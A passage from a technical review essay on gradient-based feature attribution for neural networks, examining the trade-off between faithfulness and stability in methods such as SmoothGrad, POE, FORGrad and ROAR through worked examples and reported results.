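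They also computed the attribution with the least possible infidelity for shifts that black out random square patches. On MNIST it had the lowest infidelity, 0.46, and the lowest max-sensitivity, 0.24. On ImageNet it had the lowest infidelity, 0.04 against 0.15 for the next best method, but it was the least stable, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33. For attributions scaled to length 1, that corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees between the attributions before and after the input is perturbed.

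Sampling error may explain part of the apparent trade-off in the ImageNet result. Yeh and colleagues estimated this attribution from 20,000 random samples. Their unit for ImageNet was a block of 2 by 2 pixels, and a photograph at the usual size has 12,544 of these, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST image. A fit with so many unknowns can vary considerably from one set of samples to another, even if the best attribution hardly changes. Repeating the estimate on the same photograph would show how much of the 1.33 comes from sampling error.

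### The case for a trade-off

Tan and Tian prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model being explained, so a stable model already gives stable explanations. For other models, they prove that combining them with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more stable explanations. However, an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more stable. They prove that this happens for SmoothGrad and support the argument with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

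How surprising that is depends on the definition of faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and similarity is measured by Euclidean distance. Gradient matching scores an attribution by its squared distance from the raw gradient. By this measure, the raw gradient is perfectly faithful at every input, so any smoothing that changes it reduces faithfulness.

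Smoothed gradients become less faithful to f, on average over all inputs, as the noise level σ grows. If f is a sum of waves, each frequency adds its own term to the mean squared distance between the smoothed and raw gradients. Each term grows with σ because smoothing with more noise removes more of the wave.

At a single input, the distance can fall again as σ grows. For sin(x) − 0.1 sin(10x) at x = 0, the slopes of the two waves cancel and the raw gradient is 0. With σ = 0.3, smoothing removes nearly all of the fast wave but little of the slow one, and the averaged gradient is 0.94. With σ = 3, it removes nearly all of both, and the averaged gradient is 0.01. This may be one reason Tadesse and colleagues found that changing SmoothGrad's settings had unintuitive effects on the balance between faithfulness and stability.

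For some models, smoothing neither adds stability nor reduces faithfulness. The gradient of a quadratic function such as x² is linear, so averaging it over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged, and SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient at every noise level.

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports a related trade-off between stability across retrained models and fidelity, which here too means closeness to the raw gradient. Its theory and experiments on standard image datasets suggest that Gaussian smoothing makes attributions depend less on the randomness of training, but that stronger smoothing takes them further from the raw gradient.

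An earlier trade-off, described by Lim, Lee and Kim in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021), uses yet another definition. They study maps that give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. A map is accurate if the classifier still recognises the photograph after it is multiplied by the map, and robust if this remains true when the photograph changes slightly. They derive a lower bound on how much the photograph can change before the classifier assigns the masked version a different class. All else equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the sum of the weights, so it is larger for maps that keep few pixels.

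Lim and colleagues also conclude that accuracy rises with the sum of the weights, but the inequality they cite doesn't establish this. It only puts an upper limit on the classifier's loss, and that limit rises as the weights increase. A simpler argument does support a trade-off between stability and accuracy. A map of zeros turns every photograph into the same black image, which is perfectly stable but gives the classifier nothing to recognise.

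Their own method, RelEx, learns a single map that must preserve the class across many noisy copies, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. It averages the classifier's loss over the copies instead of averaging attributions. They tested it on photographs altered to fool the classifier, and its maps restored the original class much more reliably than other methods did. But finding pixels that could support the original class is a different task from explaining why the classifier chose another one.

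Such results are hard to compare because papers use terms inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the mathematical definitions in this literature, notes that papers use the same term for different quantities and also give one quantity several names.

### The attribution with the least infidelity

Both positions follow from a single formula once the size of the shifts is explicit. The attribution with the least infidelity is an ordinary least-squares fit of the changes in output to the shifts that caused them. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives

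φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Here I Iᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the shift's entries. With one feature, φ* is a weighted average of the slopes between x − I and x, with weights proportional to I², so larger shifts count for more. The slope between two points is the average gradient along the line joining them, which is why Yeh and colleagues describe φ* as a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

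If the matrix has no inverse, as when the only shift is a jump to one baseline, several attributions tie for the lowest infidelity.

Different shifts lead to different familiar methods. If each shift sets one feature to zero, φ* multiplied by the input is the drop in output when that feature is removed. With a particular distribution over sets of features, the same product gives Shapley values. Several methods therefore rank first on infidelity when the test uses their own shifts, but this is no evidence that they suit other shifts.

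If the entries of I are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the formula reduces to the slope of the best linear fit to the outputs at noisy copies of x. By Stein's lemma, that slope is ∇f_s(x), the gradient of the smoothed model at noise level s. SmoothGrad with the same noise level therefore converges to the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for these shifts.

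The formula also gives the exact penalty for using a different attribution:

INFD(φ) = m_s + s² ‖φ − ∇f_s(x)‖²

The constant m_s is the error that remains even with the best attribution, because f isn't linear. The second term follows because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the shifts, and because the average of (I · v)² is s²‖v‖² for any fixed vector v.

For SmoothGrad with noise level σ, the penalty is s² times the squared distance between the gradients of the smoothed models f_σ and f_s. It is zero when σ = s and usually grows as σ and s move apart. As s shrinks towards zero, the best attribution approaches the raw gradient wherever f is differentiable.

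By construction, a test that uses Gaussian noise therefore favours smoothing that matches that noise, while gradient matching penalises smoothing. Neither test can settle whether smoothing makes attributions more faithful in general.

These results assume an unlimited number of noisy copies. With N copies, sampling error adds s²V/N to the expected infidelity, where V is the sum of the VarGrad scores over all features. On a high-dimensional input with an erratic gradient, V can be large enough that SmoothGrad with few copies has higher infidelity than a smoother but slightly biased alternative.

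### One function, several step sizes

A model with one feature shows how the ranking reverses. Let

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

and explain the output at x = 0. The function follows a straight line of slope 1 with a fast ripple on top. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.1, but it adds 5 to the slope at 0, so the raw gradient is 6. With σ = 0.05, smoothing multiplies the ripple's contribution by exp(−3.125), or about 0.044, and SmoothGrad converges to 1.22.

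Raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 0.058. The raw gradient predicts a rise of 0.060, which is almost exactly right, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.012, about a fifth of the actual change. Raising x by 0.5 raises the output by 0.487. Here SmoothGrad predicts 0.61, which is about a quarter too high, while the raw gradient predicts 3.0, about six times the actual change.

The raw gradient and SmoothGrad give equally accurate predictions for a step of about 0.037. The raw gradient is more accurate for smaller steps and SmoothGrad for larger ones.

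The same reversal appears in infidelity with Gaussian shifts:

| Standard deviation of the shifts | Slope with the least infidelity | Infidelity of the raw gradient (6) | Infidelity of SmoothGrad (1.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5.85 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.062 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 0.017 |

In the middle row, the shifts are the same size as SmoothGrad's noise, so SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity. Its infidelity still isn't zero, because no straight line can follow the ripple.

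Rescaling can also hide the difference between the two attributions in this example. With only one feature, multiplying either 6 or 1.22 by the right constant gives the best slope, so both attributions would have the same infidelity after the rescaling that Yeh and colleagues used. Rescaling is reasonable if users care only about the relative importance of features, but users who want to predict the size of a change need the infidelity of the scores before rescaling.

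A study's claims about faithfulness would be easier to interpret if it measured infidelity at several shift sizes. Measuring at only one size doesn't show where the ranking of two attributions changes, and a researcher can get either ranking in the table by choosing which row to use.

### Choosing the balance directly

Tadesse and colleagues propose setting the balance between stability and faithfulness explicitly. Their method, POE, finds the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of penalties. One penalty is the squared distance from the raw gradient, and another is the squared difference between the attributions at similar inputs. An optional third is on differences between the scores of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels.

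Two inputs on either side of an edge in the striped function have raw gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can choose their attributions by minimizing the sum of their squared distances from the raw gradients plus λ times the squared difference between the two attributions. The resulting pair keeps the same mean as the raw gradients, (0.5, 0.5), but its difference shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2λ. With λ = ½, the attributions are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), almost the same as SmoothGrad gives at the inputs (20, 11.9) and (20, 12.1) with σ = 0.1.

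The resemblance arises because POE is also a way of smoothing. To handle new inputs, Tadesse and colleagues treat the raw gradients as noisy observations of a smoother attribution function and estimate that function by Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method for fitting smooth functions to data. The estimates combine the gradients observed at different inputs. The main difference between λ and σ is that only λ specifies how heavily to weight a unit of instability relative to a unit of distance from the raw gradient.

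POE shows that no attribution can be best on all the properties it considers unless the model's gradient is constant. But it defines faithfulness as closeness to the raw gradient, so it treats every departure from that gradient as a loss. For f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), the move from 6 to 1.22 would count as a loss even for a user who plans to change x by 0.5. That user would do better to replace the raw gradient in the penalty with the best slope for steps of that size.

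### When an explanation has to jump

Some uses of attributions rule out stability, however much we smooth. One is recourse, where an explanation tells a person how to change their features to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution can always provide recourse and also be continuous. Continuity is a weak form of stability, requiring only that the attribution never jumps.

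Recourse sensitivity is defined for a person who can move their features by at most a distance δ and needs some level of benefit, such as a rise of τ in their score. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a reachable input that gives this benefit, whenever one exists. It may point towards any such input and have any nonzero length. This requirement is easy to meet by itself, for example by pointing to the nearest input that gives the benefit.

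The conflict appears even for f(x) = x². Suppose someone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. To the left of −0.75, only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. To the right of 0.75, only moving right works, so it must be positive. If the attribution is continuous, it must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. A score of zero gives no direction to move, even though both directions work throughout that interval.

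SmoothGrad gives 2x at every noise level and fails at x = 0. The raw gradient is also 2x, so smoothing doesn't cause the failure. With an attribution that jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, everyone would get correct advice.

The general theorem applies to any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, except in trivial cases where everyone or no one can benefit. For each such measure, Fokkema and colleagues construct a continuous model on which every continuous attribution fails. They expect the problem to be common in practice because it arises whenever moving one way helps some people, moving the other way helps others, and the two groups partly overlap.

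They illustrate it with a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness, measured by the squared difference between their average brightness levels. For one rejected picture, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable. SHAP and one version of LIME gave the person and the background the same score, so adjusting the brightness according to those scores wouldn't have increased the contrast either.

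Pointing to the nearest acceptable input always provides recourse, but the advice can change abruptly where two acceptable inputs are equally near. Suppose a classifier rejects everything inside a circle. Someone near the centre is advised to move outward, and a tiny change in their position can reverse the direction. Exact ties are rare, but Fokkema and colleagues warn that the problem isn't, because everyone close to a tie has a neighbour who would get very different advice.

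Continuous advice is possible for simpler decisions. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then each rejected input has exactly one nearest accepted input, which changes continuously as the rejected input changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few neural networks do. Another option is to report every direction that works instead of a single vector. For x² near 0, the explanation would list both left and right, and only one would remain once x was far enough from 0. Averaging the two directions would cancel them and leave no advice.

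When recourse and stability conflict, Fokkema and colleagues argue for recourse, because the explanation is meant to help people change the decision. Similar people may then receive different advice, but consistent advice would not help them if following it didn't change the decision.

### Matching the attribution to the task

Other tasks call for a different balance between faithfulness and stability. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models for compliance better with faithful explanations and reasoned about "what if" questions better with stable ones. In another study they cite, people detected biases in models better when neighbouring features had similar scores. This similarity is a third property, distinct from stability, because an attribution map can be smooth across its pixels and still change completely when the input changes slightly.

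The finding about "what if" questions is compatible with the recourse theorem because they concern different tasks. In a "what if" question, someone has a change in mind and wants to predict its effect. An attribution smoothed over changes of about that size can predict the effect better than the raw gradient, as SmoothGrad did for a step of 0.5. In recourse, the person doesn't yet know which change to make and has to use the attribution to choose a direction.

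Unlike someone planning a large change, an auditor may need to know how the model responds to small shifts, such as whether a slight difference in an applicant's income can alter a credit score. For the rippled function, an auditor using SmoothGrad with σ = 0.05 would estimate that response at about a fifth of its true size.

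## Whether the detail that smoothing removes is part of the model's computation

The raw gradient can be exact for tiny changes and still contain scattered pixels that don't help predict the effect of any likely change to a photograph. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* takes a common view that such abrupt variations in the gradient are often artifacts of the network's piecewise-linear form. Two groups of researchers have traced the scatter to the network's architecture, but one concludes that smoothing hides real behaviour and the other that it removes contamination.

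### How kinks in a model could make its gradient grainy

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* argues that the detail is part of the model's computation. Its argument has to connect two kinds of frequency. The first is how fast the model's output varies as pixel values change. SmoothGrad suppresses the fast part of this variation, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that noise with any ordinary probability density does the same at high enough frequencies, so a different kind of noise wouldn't avoid the loss. The second is how fast the scores vary from pixel to pixel across an attribution map. Fast variation of this kind makes the map look grainy.

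The paper's main theorem is that fast variation of the first kind produces fast variation of the second kind in data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The proof treats the trained network as a weighted sum of kernels, each measuring the input's similarity to one training image. For ReLU networks it uses the Laplace kernel, exp(−|d|), where d is the difference between the input and the training image. The slope of this kernel jumps from 1 to −1 as d increases through 0.

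Along a row of pixels, wherever the explained image goes from darker than the training image to brighter, d changes sign and the gradient jumps between neighbouring pixels. A smooth kernel such as exp(−d²) produces no jump, because its slope passes through 0 gradually.

This argument works only if the kernel compares the images pixel by pixel, but the paper defines its kernels by the distance ‖x − x′‖ between whole inputs. With that distance, the slope for a pixel is the difference at that pixel times a factor shared by all pixels, so the slope passes through 0 gradually even with the Laplace kernel. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the link for ordinary distances, and the evidence for it has to come from the experiments. They support it for convolutional networks, whose gradients became less grainy when the researchers trained them with smoother activation functions.

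### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

The paper measures the graininess of an attribution map in four steps:

1. Replace each pixel's score with its rank within the map.
2. Split the ranked map into waves across the image and compute the power of each wave, which is its squared height.
3. Average the power over all directions, which leaves one value S(ω) for each frequency ω.
4. Multiply each frequency by its power and add up the results.

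The result is the expected frequency:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

If the powers sum to 1, this is the average frequency in the map. For example, ignoring overall brightness, a row of eight pixels with scores (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has an expected frequency of about 1.3 cycles per row, while a row with alternating scores (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) has an expected frequency of 4.

The explanation gap measures faithfulness. It is the squared difference between the gradients of the original model f and a surrogate f̃, summed over the data:

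G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The function x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a raw gradient of 6 at x = 0, where SmoothGrad gives 1.22, so this point contributes 4.78², or about 23, to the gap.

When we write the gap in terms of waves, each wave counts in proportion to its power times its squared frequency, ω², so fast variation dominates. A surrogate that leaves out the ripple 0.1 sin(50x) has an output error of at most 0.1, but its average squared slope error is 12.5. A surrogate that leaves out sin(x) can have an output error of 1, but its average squared slope error is 0.5. The gap is therefore 25 times as large for the first surrogate, although it predicts the output much better.

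Many attribution methods have no explicit surrogate to put into this formula. The paper therefore uses a proxy, the change in expected frequency from the raw gradient to the attribution e:

ΔEF = |EF(∇f) − EF(e)|

The researchers measured both quantities on 1,000 images per network. The small network in the table is convolutional and was trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ViT-B16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches. All values are scaled by 10⁴, and the differences don't always match exactly because of rounding.

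| Attribution | Small ReLU network, EF and ΔEF | ResNet50, EF and ΔEF | ViT-B16, EF and ΔEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390, 0 | 0.263, 0 | 0.222, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, 0.104 | 0.247, 0.017 | 0.221, 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396, 0.007 | 0.253, 0.010 | 0.221, 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300, 0.090 | 0.294, 0.031 | 0.222, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293, 0.097 | 0.133, 0.130 | 0.181, 0.041 |

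An earlier version of the paper gives Grad-CAM's expected frequency on ResNet50 as 1.133, which doesn't fit the printed ΔEF of 0.130. The published version corrects it to 0.133, which fits.

SmoothGrad lowered expected frequency by 27% on the small network, 6% on ResNet50 and less than 1% on the transformer. If ΔEF measures what smoothing loses, the loss seems to depend heavily on the network. But ΔEF also depends on the number of noisy copies. With few copies, an averaged map still contains sampling error, which can be as fine-grained as the gradients, so a small ΔEF may mean only that too few copies were averaged.

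The transformer results also complicate the claim that ReLU kinks cause the grain. A ViT-B16 trained on Imagenette with ReLUs had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than one trained with GELU, a smooth activation function (0.248). *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* suggests that transformers may correspond to a different kind of kernel from the one in its theory.

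### What the gap and its proxy leave out

The explanation gap, like gradient matching, gives the raw gradient a perfect score on every model by definition, so we can't use it to judge whether the raw gradient's detail is useful.

ΔEF is a weaker measure, because it compares only how grainy two maps are. Suppose the raw gradient gives a row of pixels the scores (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and another attribution gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The second gets every pixel wrong, but both have the same spectrum, so ΔEF is 0. The paper presents this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. Halving every score changes the explanation gap but also leaves ΔEF at 0, because the first step in computing ΔEF keeps only the ranks.

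A ΔEF near 0 is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the attribution method. Guided backpropagation changes how signals pass back through ReLUs, but the pretrained transformer uses GELU, so the method should produce the same map as the raw gradient there, and the 0 reflects that match. Integrated gradients has a ΔEF of only 0.007 on the small network, but its map can be just as grainy as the raw gradient and still differ greatly from it.

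ΔEF also counts a change in either direction. On ResNet50, guided backpropagation made the map grainier, so its ΔEF of 0.031 can't be a loss caused by smoothing.

ΔEF serves as a proxy for the explanation gap because, with a Laplace kernel, the two grow or shrink at the same rate as the kernel's width changes. They may still rank different attributions of one network in different orders. SmoothGrad doesn't need a proxy because it estimates the gradient of its own surrogate, so researchers could compute the explanation gap directly from the two maps and allow for sampling error.

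### Grain from pooling and striding

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They attribute much of the grain to downsampling, the steps at which a convolutional network shrinks its internal maps of the image.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, and the backward pass sends the block's entire gradient to that value. If the first of four values is the largest and the block's gradient is 4, max-pooling passes back (4, 0, 0, 0), while average-pooling passes back (1, 1, 1, 1). A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) explains that the backward pass through such a layer inserts zeros between the gradient's entries and then filters the result, which can leave a regular pattern across the image.

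Muzellec and colleagues found checkerboard patterns in ResNet50's gradients just after the backward pass went through the downsampling steps. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made the high frequencies much weaker. In VGG16, max-pooling added less high-frequency power with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

The evidence for this cause is good, but it doesn't show that the detail is an error. The function max(a, b) is a max-pooling unit with two inputs. At (20, 5) its gradient is (1, 0), and the 0 is correct because small changes in b don't affect the output.

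The same is true of striding. For example, a model might sum each group of three neighbouring pixels in a long row, moving along two pixels each time, and then add up the results. Every second pixel belongs to two groups and the others to one, so the gradient alternates 1, 2, 1, 2 away from the ends. Raising a pixel in two groups by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, while raising its neighbour by 0.1 raises the output by only 0.1.

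SmoothGrad leaves this pattern unchanged at every noise level because the model is linear. A spatial filter would replace every pixel's score with 1.5. That score is wrong for a change to a single pixel, but exactly right if neighbouring pixels change together in pairs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often change together.

### Untrained networks have it too

Untrained versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 showed the same jumps in high-frequency power after downsampling, so grain in a trained network's gradient isn't evidence that training produced it.

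Balduzzi and colleagues also studied untrained networks, and their proof explains why gradients at different inputs shatter, or become unrelated, as networks get deeper. A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if all its units are on. For a typical pair of inputs, a unit that is on for one has a 50% chance of being on for the other, so the fraction of active paths common to both inputs halves with every layer. With random weights, different paths contribute independently, so the correlation between the two gradients halves as well.

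Skip connections alone slow this decay to (¾)ᴸ, so the correlation is about 0.06 after ten layers. The predicted correlation is 0.7 after 100 layers if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals during training, and each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

This shattering of the gradients made training harder. Balduzzi and colleagues prevented it with starting weights that make the network behave as a linear function at first. With these weights, a very deep network without skip connections trained about as well on CIFAR-10 as one that had them.

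In the trained networks of *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, depth hardly affected the graininess of gradients, and skip connections slightly increased it. This doesn't contradict the findings of Balduzzi and colleagues, because they compare gradients at different inputs, whereas expected frequency compares neighbouring pixels within one gradient. An attribution can be both very stable and grainy, like the alternating pattern of the strided model.

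### FORGrad and its cut-off

Muzellec and colleagues propose removing the grain with a method called FORGrad. It splits the gradient into waves across the image, deletes those above a cut-off frequency and recombines the rest. The filtered gradient can then replace the original in any method that uses gradients.

To choose the cut-off, they try values ranging from no filtering to almost complete filtering on 1,280 photographs. For each value, they run the insertion and deletion tests, adding or removing the top-scoring pixels first. They keep the cut-off for which the insertion score minus the deletion score is highest on average, and repeat the search for every combination of network and attribution method.

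They then tested FORGrad on 1,280 other photographs. The table gives their results for ResNet50. µFidelity is the correlation between the scores of random sets of pixels and the fall in the model's output when those pixels are set to a baseline. The last column shows how much an attribution changes when noise is added to the photograph.

| Attribution | Insertion minus deletion, before and after filtering (higher is better) | µFidelity, before and after (higher is better) | Change under noise, before and after (lower is better) |
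|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18, 0.28 | 0.40, 0.39 | 0.67, 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23, 0.37 | 0.45, 0.44 | 0.22, 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24, 0.31 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.72, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.45, 0.46 | 0.003, 0.005 |

RISE, which masks random parts of the image and uses no gradients, had the highest insertion-minus-deletion score, 0.41. But it took 626 seconds per 100 images, compared with 48 seconds for filtered SmoothGrad. FORGrad is an effective method for users who want high scores on this test with little computing time.

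Filtering helped less consistently on other networks. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it raised the raw gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07. On a vision transformer, the raw gradient's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. Muzellec and colleagues expected a smaller benefit there because transformers don't use max-pooling.

### What the gains show about the detail

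FORGrad was tested on new photographs, but with the same measure used to choose its cut-off. The gain shows that the cut-off also works on other photographs, but not that the deleted detail was unfaithful. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that methods such as RISE may do well because their objectives resemble the tests. FORGrad has the same advantage because it uses the test measure to choose its filter.

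The best cut-off also varied between attribution methods on the same network, and it often changed again when µFidelity was the measure. If the cut-off separated computation from artifact inside the network, we'd expect it to depend less on the method and the measure.

In one example, the best cut-off for the gradient multiplied by the input is 10 cycles per image. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, this removes everything that repeats more often than about once every 22 pixels. The filter removes both the patterns from repeated downsampling, which can recur every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and any learned response to texture at those scales, because it can't separate patterns of the same width by their origin.

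The gains came almost entirely from the insertion part of the score, which is measured by adding pixels to an empty image. This may be because a connected patch is easier for a network to recognise there than scattered dots. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced removed pixels with random noise, filtering raised the raw gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened its deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. Across seven methods, insertion improved for six, while deletion improved for one and worsened for five.

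They checked for such a bias using random maps that contained either one smooth blob or the same pixels scattered. The blobs scored 0.187 on insertion, compared with 0.179 for the scattered pixels. This difference is far too small to explain a gain of 0.10, although a blob on the right object might benefit more than one in a random place.

In the same check, µFidelity was much higher for the scattered maps, at 0.31 against 0.14. Muzellec and colleagues give this as the reason µFidelity didn't improve after filtering. If they are right, the very small drop in the score is mild evidence in FORGrad's favour.

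In the most relevant experiment, which doesn't use pixel rankings, Muzellec and colleagues changed the input by an amount ε and compared the model's new output with the linear prediction f(x) + ε∇f(x). When they used filtered gradients instead, the error stayed close to that of the unfiltered gradient, even under heavy filtering. The error was much larger when they shuffled the gradient's entries or replaced them with zeros or random noise. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative.

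How much this shows depends on how ε is spread over the pixels, which the formula doesn't specify. If a change contains no detail finer than the cut-off, the filtered and raw gradients give the same prediction, because multiplying the filtered gradient by a change is the same as multiplying the raw gradient by the filtered change, and filtering doesn't alter such a change. The test can therefore detect lost information only if ε contains finer detail. If it does, we also need to know whether real photographs ever change that way.

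### An experiment that would separate the two views

Where the model is differentiable, every detail in an accurately computed raw gradient belongs to the function the model computes, whatever produced that detail. Whether the detail affects the model's outputs under realistic input changes is a separate question, which depends on the changes and requires an experiment to answer.

Let s be the smoothed attribution and d the detail that smoothing removed, so that the raw gradient is s + d. Collect many realistic changes v to an input, such as the differences between consecutive video frames. For each change, use s to predict the new output, and then test whether d explains the remaining error:

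f(x + v) − f(x) − s · v ≈ b × (d · v)

A fitted b near 1 means that the removed detail correctly predicts the missing part of the change, while a value near 0 means that it has no predictive value for these changes. By the definition of a derivative, b must approach 1 as the changes become small, so the result is informative only when reported with the size of the changes.

The function x + 0.1 sin(50x) at x = 0 shows both outcomes. Here s is 1.22 and d is 4.78. For a step of 0.01, the output rises 0.046 more than s predicts. This remainder is close to the 0.048 that d predicts, so b is 0.96. For a step of 0.5, the remainder is −0.123, but d predicts 2.39, so b is about −0.05.

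A study would also need to report how much of the variation in the output d explains. If realistic changes contain almost no fine detail, d · v will be close to 0, and the detail will make no practical difference even if b is 1. As a control, researchers could shuffle the entries of d among the pixels while leaving s intact. Muzellec and colleagues shuffled the whole gradient, which also destroys the coarse structure, so their control can't show whether the fine detail affected the output.

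Changes between video frames would be the wrong test of security, because an attacker can choose changes that never occur naturally. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* supports its view partly with work in which changing a single pixel fooled a network. In the strided model, an attacker could choose 100 pixels that are away from the ends of the row, raise the 50 that count twice by 0.1 and lower the other 50 by 0.1. The output would rise by 5, but the filtered gradient would predict no change. Someone checking that model for such weaknesses would need the alternating pattern, even if d had explained nothing on video frames.

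## What removal, retraining and randomisation tests show

Infidelity measured with Gaussian shifts favours smoothing that matches those shifts, and gradient matching always favours the raw gradient. Tests that delete pixels or randomise a network's weights have neither bias, but an attribution can do well on them for reasons that have little to do with the network, such as how closely its top pixels cluster.

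### Deleting pixels and retraining

Removal tests can lower a network's accuracy merely by producing unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues designed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to rule this out:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

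An attribution method does better on this test when the retrained network is less accurate. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs, and trained five networks for every setting.

With a random 90% of pixels removed, the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

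Raw gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than random deletion. For raw gradients and integrated gradients, averaging over noisy copies gave worse results than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets. Squaring a single map did only slightly better than random, so SmoothGrad-Squared's large gain required both squaring and averaging. Hooker and colleagues did not determine why the two methods succeeded, but noticed that they seemed to delete whole objects while the others deleted scattered pixels.

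ROAR measures how much accuracy a network loses when it is retrained without the deleted pixels, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them. Suppose feature 1 is a signal plus noise, and features 2 and 3 are both copies of that noise. A model that subtracts feature 2 from feature 1 recovers the signal exactly. Deleting feature 2 leaves the noise in this model's output, but ROAR would rate feature 2 as unimportant because a retrained model can subtract feature 3 instead and be just as accurate.

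The same thing happened in an artificial test that Hooker and colleagues present as a success for ROAR. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label, but all 16 shared a source of noise. When they removed the other 12 features first, a fixed linear model quickly lost accuracy, whereas retrained models lost none until the informative features started being removed. But the fixed model did depend on those 12 features, because a least-squares model generally gives them nonzero weights to help cancel the noise.

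### Signed scores and retraining

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute ROAR's poor results for gradient methods mainly to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores are removed last, even though they may be very important.

The pixels that remain after deletion can reveal the class. For example, part of a 7 also looks like a 1, so a classifier may give that stroke a negative score for 7 and a positive score for 1. Deleting the highest-scoring pixels removes the stroke from pictures of 1 but leaves it in pictures of 7, so a retrained network can recognise a 7 from the stroke alone.

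Cai and colleagues state a theorem that such shared features always become more informative after the deletion, but its proof relies on an approximation that can fail, so the leak is possible but not certain. For example, with three equally common classes, a pattern might appear in every image of class A, a tenth of the images of class B and none of class C. If the deletion removes the pattern only from class A, the information it carries about class B falls from 0.13 bits to 0.05.

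Their experiments reproduced the earlier ROAR result. With 90% of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, retrained networks reached 63.3% accuracy when the pixels were removed at random, 74.1% when they were ranked by raw gradients and 84.2% when they were ranked by SmoothGrad. They then reversed the test by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of pixels and deleting the rest, so higher accuracy is better. Raw gradients reached 72.6% and SmoothGrad 83.5%, both well above random.

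The two SmoothGrad results are nearly equal, so the pixels it ranked lowest were about as informative as those it ranked highest. This makes sense because a gradient's sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, not whether the pixel supports the class. A dark pixel can support the class by being dark, in which case its gradient is negative. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which gives the pixel's contribution to the output. Its top pixels gave 83.9% and its bottom pixels 79.5%.

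SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative scores, so Cai and colleagues consider it unfair to compare them with signed maps in ROAR. Removing the signs can't explain the whole gap between the two kinds of map, since squaring a single map also removes them and helped only slightly.

Cai and colleagues also tried retraining only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the training images, to save time and stay closer to the original network. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after they removed 40% of the pixels. "Keep" means removing the pixels with the lowest signed scores, and "delete" means removing those with the largest absolute scores. Swin-T is a vision transformer.

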